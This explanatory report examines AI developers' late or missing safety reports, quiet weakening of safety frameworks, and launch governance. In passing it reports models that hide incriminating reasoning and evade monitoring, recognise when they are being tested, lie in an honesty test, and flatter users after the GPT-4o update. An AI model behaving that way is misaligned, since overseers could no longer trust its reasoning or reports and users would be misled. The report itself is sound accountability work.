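Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he offered two possible explanations: Google hadn't finished its safety tests, or it had decided to withhold the results until every user had the model. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments.

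By 9 May, Google had added the missing results. The model had not reached any Critical Capability Level, but it had passed an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google sets these thresholds well below the critical levels to give itself time to prepare. It thought a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, so it planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. People may therefore have used the model for up to 45 days before outsiders could read about the alert.

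Google did not date the tests in the updated card, so Bankston's question remains open. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under its method, if one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next scheduled tests will stay below the critical level. By its own rules, Google may not have needed a full set of results for Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it.

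Google published a longer technical report in late June, three months after the release and shortly after making the model generally available. In it, the company again reported that the model had reached no critical level.

In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. In April, Google had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked about this.

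Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline, so Google could deny breaking its word. But a promise to inform the public about a model's risks is much less useful if the company can keep it after millions of people have started using the model.

### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI's deep research tool, which browses the web and writes long reports, ran on an early version of the then-unreleased o3. OpenAI released the tool to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, on 2 February 2025. It published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the day it began offering the tool to Plus subscribers at $20 a month, as Willison noted.

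OpenAI kept to its stated plan, having said in advance that the card would come with this wider release. According to *We're in Deep Research*, the company believed that a release limited to Pro users did not oblige it to publish anything, although it tested the model before that release. The delay therefore affected what outsiders knew about the model. But anyone willing to pay $200 could already use the tool, including people who wanted to misuse it.

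On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but OpenAI advertised it as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o at some kinds of programming, and paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time.

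A weaker model probably adds little to what a criminal can do if the company already sells a stronger one that it has tested, but it can still be misaligned in new ways. According to the Wikipedia article *GPT 4.1*, an outside team led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and another at the security start-up SplxAI later found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o.

### Grok 4

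xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. When Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether one existed, the company did not reply. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

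xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release, and contains results that outsiders would have wanted in July. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the web version of Grok 4 scored 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI stressed that such a score measures knowledge that could help someone build a weapon and doesn't necessarily mean a higher risk. It also reported that its safeguards made the model refuse almost all harmful requests.

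### Have the delays become shorter?

| Model | Public release | First card | Lag | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Card due when Plus users got access |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" release |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – | "Not a frontier model" |
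| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None given |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 0 days | – |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 days | – |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | None given for this model |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | Not stated on card | 7 April 2026 | Unknown | – |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 days | – |
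| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 days | – |

The lags have shrunk, though the table exaggerates the improvement. It includes the 2025 models because their cards were late or missing, but other models that year had cards on time. OpenAI (2025) published cards with GPT-4.5 in February and o3 in April.

Google's improvement is clearer. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives only the date each card was last published or updated, but a card last updated on launch day must have existed by then. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes a record pace for these smaller models, and the dates on their cards are consistent with it. Fast releases therefore don't have to make reports late. The lag for Gemini 4 Argon is unclear because the date on its card, 13 October 2026, may be that of a later update.

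xAI also improved. It dated xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) 17 November 2025, the day it released that model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed in April, but without a release date to compare it with.

### Longer reports, weaker assurance

OpenAI's newest reports are at least as detailed overall as its earlier ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far longer than the company's 2025 cards and includes unflattering results, such as the finding that the model was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to spot. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-6.2 Astra card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

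A longer safety report does not always give readers more assurance. *GPT 5.5 The System Card* called that model's tests "pretty thin" and doubted that they would detect new dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, which makes its good results less reassuring. OpenAI warned in the GPT-6 Astra card that finding no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

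Safety reports published on launch day may need correcting. Within three weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had clarified its account of the alignment tests, removed a confusing chart and corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. It listed these changes at the top of the card. A prompt report with a public log of corrections is more useful than a polished report published a month later.

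Some models get much shorter safety reports. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. An addendum is sensible for a small update, but OpenAI decides which updates count as small.

### The words that decide whether a report is due

The White House signatories promised reports on "significant" public releases more powerful than the "current industry frontier". Whether a company has promised a report on a given model can therefore depend on whether the release is significant, whether it is public, and how the model compares with its rivals. The companies' own policies add further conditions.

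Three possible rules give very different due dates for the same models:

| When a report is due | Deep research | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as any member of the public can use or buy access | 2 February | 25 March | 14 April |
| At public release, but only if the model leads the industry | Arguably 2 February | 25 March | Never |
| When limited or experimental access ends | 25 February | June | 14 April |

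Under the first rule, the reports on deep research and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about three weeks late. Under the third, OpenAI was on time and Google published its first card about two months early. The first and third rules require a report for GPT-4.1, but the second does not.

A company that decides which models to label experimental can therefore decide when its safety reports are due. Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). Google lists no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only". It also changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's label. Its April model card called the March version "Preview", but in May it renamed that version "Experimental" and used "Preview" for the successor. By then, Google had offered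 the model widely to US college students.

There are good reasons to treat an early version differently, because it may change every week and a full report on each version would take time away from testing the model. These reasons apply best to a small trial with a fixed end date. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4.5 even though it called the model a "research preview", so the label does not make reporting impractical.

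Companies can also use a model's label to excuse poor results. xAI's framework allowed a model to lie in at most 50% of cases in one honesty test. Its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 lied in 71.9% of cases, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

None of the three rules covers models that only a company's own staff use. OpenAI warned about Astra in August 2026 but did not publish its full account of the model's internal use until the September release. The account describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that can alert staff to stop its work, and a period of restricted use before more employees got access. Even under the UK lawmakers' definition of deployment, Google would not have had to publish such information before a public release,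 though some newer laws require more.

### Reports on a different version

A safety report can come out on time and still rely on tests of an earlier version of the model. Before releasing an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, Google repeated only some of the tests for dangerous capabilities, and the ones it repeated were all in cybersecurity. For biological weapons, deception and automated AI research, it relied on the March version's results. The two versions did about equally well on the repeated tests, which supports Google's view that little had changed, but only for cybersecurity.

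The tests in Grok 4's model card cover the versions available in August, with the safeguards xAI had by then. xAI had already changed the model's instructions after the July launch because Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. Readers therefore can't use the card to judge how well protected the model was in July.

Critics objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro with a card only for a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks, and noted that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it said the Pro version was the same model using extra computing power to work on a question in parallel. If that is also true of GPT-5.4 Pro, the Thinking card covers much of the risk,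 but the extra computing power could still push a model over a capability threshold that it had narrowly missed.

OpenAI later recognised this possibility in the GPT-5.5 card, quoted in *GPT-5.5 system card*. The company said it tests the Pro version separately "in certain cases", when the extra computing power could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

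## Safety frameworks rewritten before they bind

If a company's next model would break a rule in its safety framework, the company can change the rule. Companies have good reason to revise these frameworks, because they wrote the first versions before they knew much about the models the rules would cover. But a rule does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it whenever obeying it becomes difficult.

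### How much changes, and how much companies disclose

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and anything each developer had published about its changes. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks at least once. For twelve revisions, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. Zhu listed new commitments separately. The comparison produced 710 entries in all.

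A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't.

In eight of the twelve revisions, the company had published some account of what it had changed. The other four were all by xAI, which published none. For each material change in the eight, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number that the account mentions only vaguely and *S* the number that it doesn't mention at all, there are two possible rates of silent revision:

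strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, contained 41 commitments when it was published in December 2023. In the second version, from April 2025, OpenAI kept nine of them without a material change, strengthened two, and weakened, removed or moved 30. It also added ten, for a total of 42 material changes. In its account of the changes, OpenAI clearly announced 18, mentioned 14 vaguely and left out ten. The strict rate, which counts both vague mentions and omissions, is therefore 24/42, or 57%. The lenient rate, which counts only omissions, is 10/42, or 24%. One of the ten omitted changes concerned a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. The second version keeps only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

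Across the eight revisions, 64% of material changes were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in the twelve revisions, 75% weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Companies were also less open about weakenings, 70% of which were silent under the strict standard, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The 75% share of weakenings leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower the share to about 48%. That would be too generous, since some additions are trivial, but a reader who sees only the 75% could wrongly conclude that the frameworks are mostly shrinking.

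The gap between 70% and 52% nearly disappears under the lenient standard, which gives 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but describe them less clearly. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. It later announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but it had dropped the number and the dates, which made the threshold harder to apply.

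Some companies have been more open about their changes. Meta wrote in its 2026 changelog that it had changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A year earlier, however, it had replaced its framework with an altered file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. In June 2026, xAI replaced its 50% limit on how often a model could lie in an honesty test with a general standard of acceptable risk, and published no explanation.

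Zhu used an AI model, Claude, to code the changes, then personally reviewed the disputed and uncertain entries. Other runs of Claude checked the results, but no second person did. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. Two other Claude models agreed only moderately with the final codes on whether a company had announced a change. They scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

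The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The rates also weight all material changes equally, so Microsoft reviewing its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as a company dropping a promise to pause.

Finally, the rates exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked. With a redline, no change is silent, but readers must still work out which changes matter. Zhu compared the redline for one small revision with Anthropic's written summaries. The redline showed all five material changes, while the summaries clearly announced only three.

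### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI published its second framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. It said the update focused more sharply on the risks that mattered most. To qualify for full tracking, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm had to be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI moved persuasion, such as a model's ability to change people's political views, out of its safety framework and into its other policies. It placed nuclear and radiological risks in a new research category, for which it was still developing tests. Those may be sensible priorities, but a model could now become much more persuasive without triggering the framework's safeguards.

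The update also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that the overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, they gain little from OpenAI's, and OpenAI would lose customers by withholding it.

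The difficulty is that the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. Suppose that a poorly protected model would create a 10% chance of a catastrophe if it were the only one available. If a rival has already released one, a second might raise the chance from 10% to 11%. OpenAI could call that increase small, and a third company could say the same about the next one. (These figures are only illustrative.)

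OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a careless rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards in response. But if every company adopted a similar clause, the others could lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several developers measured their risks relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

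OpenAI announced this clause, but its twelve-item changelog did not mention a footnote about models derived from other models. Under the footnote, a model that OpenAI makes by compressing or further training one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. This is reasonable for a smaller copy of a weak model, but less so for a model trained further in a field such as virology.

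### Anthropic's change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025, it was preparing to launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter level than it had applied to earlier models. The ASL-3 security standard required strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal model weights, including criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees.

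On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect model weights from employees. The promise had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A footnote to version 2.2 also excluded anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic still promised to protect the weights from other employees. It called the change "a minor revision" on its page of updates.

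The significance of the change depends on how many people could request access. If only a few engineers could, the standard still covered nearly all staff, but if most researchers could, it no longer covered the people best placed to steal a model. The change may also have weakened protection against outsiders, since criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account.

Anthropic reasoned that theft contributed little to the main danger ASL-3 was meant to address, which was that a model might help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. An amateur probably couldn't steal a model from Anthropic. But someone else could steal it and publish the weights, letting amateurs use it without Anthropic's filters.

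Critics asked whether Anthropic's security had met the old standard. If not, the company may have weakened the standard because it was about to miss it. But the old rules allowed a company that needed ASL-3 security and didn't have it to use temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. Only Anthropic's internal records could show whether it needed the change to comply.

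Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, without being sure the model needed it. It loosened one part of the standard, but adopted the standard earlier than it might have had to.

By then, Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. It launched Opus 4 without a public definition of ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's main version history did not clearly mention the removal, although a redline on the same page did.

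### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It later weakened this promise in stages.

In October 2024, Anthropic gave itself the option of using temporary measures first. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Version 2.2 still required a pause in one situation. If a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this requirement too.

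The promise also had an exception from the start. According to GovAI, Anthropic could originally loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had begun with demanding requirements, which the company could lower if its rivals didn't match them. Version 3.0 begins with more modest requirements, which the company raises if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new version kept the ASL-3 protections already in place, but protection against theft by foreign governments, which Anthropic had expected to need for more capable models, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

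Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

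The second reason was political: Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and become more interested in economic growth and competition. The third reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that said security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

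Anthropic published an explanation of about 14,000 words but no redline showing what had changed. Zhu counted 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. The explanation did not mention 27 of the changes even in general terms, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

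### Karnofsky's argument about costly thresholds

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to assess risks honestly. If a model's test results were unclear, and Anthropic had to stop for two years if it decided the model had crossed a threshold, its staff would have a strong reason to decide that the model had not crossed it or that the existing safeguards were good enough. With milder consequences, they could more easily admit that the risk may be high.

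Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar extent. He didn't think Anthropic should do either unilaterally.

Two decisions about Claude models are consistent with his argument. In May 2025, when ASL-3 safeguards were practical to apply, Anthropic applied them to Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If it could, Anthropic would have had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the possibility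 was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0, leaving only a higher one for automated AI research. A critic could reasonably say that the rule disappeared just as it was about to matter. In its defence, Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

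Karnofsky also argued that a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to stop people from tricking its models into giving certain kinds of dangerous help. This required work from many teams with other priorities, such as those handling operations, customers and partnerships. The policy gave them a common goal, and Karnofsky believed the resulting safeguards were stronger than Anthropic would otherwise have built. He thought the effect on security was more mixed, because the next level was so far out of reach that it no longer helped people plan. Version 3.0 therefore includes a public roadmap of goals the company thinks it can meet, although Karnofsky acknowledged these might have less force without the threat of a delay.

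He identifies a real problem, but weakening the consequences is only one solution. Anthropic could instead have let an independent body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that the people deciding would not lose money by finding that it had. The new policy also leaves some of the pressure in place, because a report that a model is very dangerous could still frighten customers and attract regulators, even if it doesn't require a pause.

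### Anthropic's argument about rivals

Anthropic also said that stopping unilaterally would not make the world safer, and that if it fell behind, it would lose influence over the industry and the ability to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky added that a pause would make the company look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

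This argument depends on how close the rivals are, whether any would follow Anthropic's example, and whether they are less careful. A company with a six-month lead could pause for two months and still be ahead, and Anthropic still promises to delay when no competitor is close behind.

Every developer can also make this argument, because each can believe that it is more responsible than the others. If they all act on it, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer to slow down together. GovAI concluded that Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since only rules that bind everyone would solve this problem. It found that the company was taking some steps in this direction, but fewer than the company's own reasoning called for.

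### People who relied on the promise

Karnofsky said a voluntary pause had never been a main purpose of these policies. He wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a commitment to act alone. He had been writing about exceptions for reckless competitors since 2023.

Other Anthropic employees had given a different impression. In an earlier online exchange quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, who worked there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the text stated the conditions, not that they would never change.

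Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where people discuss AI safety, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argued that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking its promise, because belief in that promise had helped it answer critics and made safety-minded people more willing to work there.

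Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported version 3.0, accepted part of this criticism. He said that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He also said that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. The public policy contained the promise to pause for the next 13 months, and Anthropic revised the policy twice in that time without warning readers that the promise might be removed.

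According to Zvi Mowshowitz, staff discuss many ideas that a company never adopts, and Anthropic's board approved the change only shortly before the announcement. He credited the company with announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but concluded that readers should treat its remaining commitments as statements of intent. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company without a policy could also do.

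GovAI's reviewers were negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a company attracts far more attention by breaking such a promise than by admitting in a published report that the risk is high. They also worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports.

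But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had to argue that its model added little risk, even if this wasn't true. They preferred that Anthropic change the promise openly and disclose more information, particularly about models that only its staff can use. They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

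### Do release dates cause revisions?

The timing of some revisions looks suspicious. The table lists every numbered revision by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from October 2024 to February 2026.

| Revised framework | Date | Next major release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22 October 2024 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February 2025 | 1 |
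| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 1 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 57 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (limited access), 7 April 2026 | 42 |

Four of the seven revisions came within eight days of a major release. If a company releases a model every 60 days and revises its framework on a random day, the chance that the next release comes within eight days is 8/60, or 13%, so about one revision in seven would be that close by chance. If the company releases a model every 30 days, the chance is 27%, or about two in seven. If it releases one every week, every revision will be that close.

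A short gap is weaker evidence when companies release models more often. Four out of seven is still more than expected for releases every month or two, but the sample is tiny. The result also depends on which releases count as major, and the fourth case falls exactly on the eight-day limit.

Even if companies do tend to revise their safety frameworks shortly before releases, the cause could be innocent. A company that has been working on a new framework for months may want to finish it before the next launch so it can judge the new model by the new rules. Testing a more capable model can also expose flaws in the old rules. In both cases, the release date affects when the company revises its framework but not what it changes.

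Whether the next model would have broken the old rule is more informative than the timing of the change. OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of the areas it still tracked, so it could release the model without relying on the clause on rivals. The close timing is therefore weak evidence that the launch caused that change, although OpenAI did release o3 without a formal assessment of persuasion.

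The case for deadline pressure is strongest for Anthropic's May 2025 revision, because the company loosened a security standard it was about to apply to Opus 4. But nobody has shown publicly that Anthropic would have failed the old standard.

No particular deadline caused the version 3.0 revision, though competition may have. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and he said that no existing model had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to avoid a long pause at some point in the next few years, not a delay to an imminent launch.

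### Changes without reasons

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They argued that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a lower standard unless companies list each change and justify it.

Researchers scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic, whose framework was then version 2.2, had the highest score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. A company that combined the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

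The scores are stricter than they may appear. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and some of the reviewers had helped write the standard they used. The reviewers also scored only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a vague policy would do badly.

Vague safety commitments make later changes harder to criticise. A company that promises to pause "as appropriate" can decide not to pause without revising anything, whereas one that names a specific threshold has to revise its policy publicly to do the same. If critics punish only visible revisions, companies will have a reason to write vague policies that never need revising.

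## The decision to launch: warnings overruled and releases held back

Even under the strictest safety framework, someone has to read the test results and decide whether to go ahead. At the leading AI companies, that person is usually an executive whose advisers can object but can't block the decision. Some launches have gone ahead despite a warning or without a required approval. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back finished models and postponed training, and in most cases no published rule required this.

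### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership act without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster" a launch. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

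OpenAI wrote its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what could change that. Investigators could consult this record after an accident. But the policy refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides.

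Stopping a training run at OpenAI takes less authority than stopping a launch. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under rules announced in August 2026, staff must pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert about the model's behaviour is a false alarm. The chief executive can go ahead with a launch even if the advisers are unsure about it.

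In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company have structured safety documentation before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve it. Mowshowitz would add the board and technical staff as approvers, so that the power to say no isn't limited to one level of management.

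At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the launch decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. Both are co-founders with large holdings in the company, so requiring both to approve doesn't bring in someone with a different financial interest. The board can overrule them, and an independent trust elects most of the board.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews new models, and its AGI Safety Council advises on the most extreme risks. Under the company's framework, a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body accepts the case that its risks are low enough. The framework doesn't name the person who makes the final decision, so an outsider wouldn't know whom to question afterwards.

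### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching because the morning was forecast to be cold. They feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and they didn't want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

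NASA managers challenged this on a conference call, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk among themselves. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

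The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that the danger had come to look normal over several years. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

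Engineers came to accept O-ring damage in small steps. The shuttle's design allowed none, but they found some after the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the seals would still hold with margin to spare, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, which seemed to confirm their reasoning. When later flights showed worse damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. They documented each decision and had a plausible argument for it.

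On the last evening, the burden of proof also changed. NASA's reviews normally required engineers to show that a flight was safe, but Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that this one wasn't. Their evidence looked weak because it focused on flights with damaged seals, and those had taken place in both warm and cool weather. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without seal damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. NASA and Thiokol had these records before the launch but hadn't combined them.

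The commission gave schedule pressure more weight than Vaughan did, and NASA had already postponed this launch several times. The two explanations are compatible, because a tight schedule makes people want to accept a risk, and they can justify it more easily if they have accepted it before.

An AI developer could follow the same steps by shortening one model's tests, seeing nothing go wrong, and making the shorter period the standard for the next model. OpenAI's single week of internal tests for GPT-4o in 2024 could have set such a precedent, although a team member later said they didn't want to repeat it. The comparison with the shuttle is weaker for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw it after launch.

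### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and told angry people they were right to be angry. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For the update, OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

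OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the update too eager to agree with people, but that users who had it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

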